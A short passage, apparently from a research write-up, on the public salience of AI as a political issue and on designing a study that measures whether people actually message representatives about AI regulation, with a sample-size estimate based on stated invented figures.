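Issue salience probably has more room to rise. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. That ranking predates the Hugging Face incident, so researchers would need a new measurement. The Facebook article also raised salience about twice as much as it raised support for regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that making AI more politically salient creates demand for policies to reduce its risks, though it could also motivate opponents of those policies.

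Willingness to act may be the most useful outcome for campaigners, since many people who support regulation have never asked a politician for it. The researchers could count how many participants send the message to their representative, rather than rely on promises to send it. If 5% of one group and 7% of another sent it (invented figures), about 2,200 people per group would be enough to detect the difference reliably.
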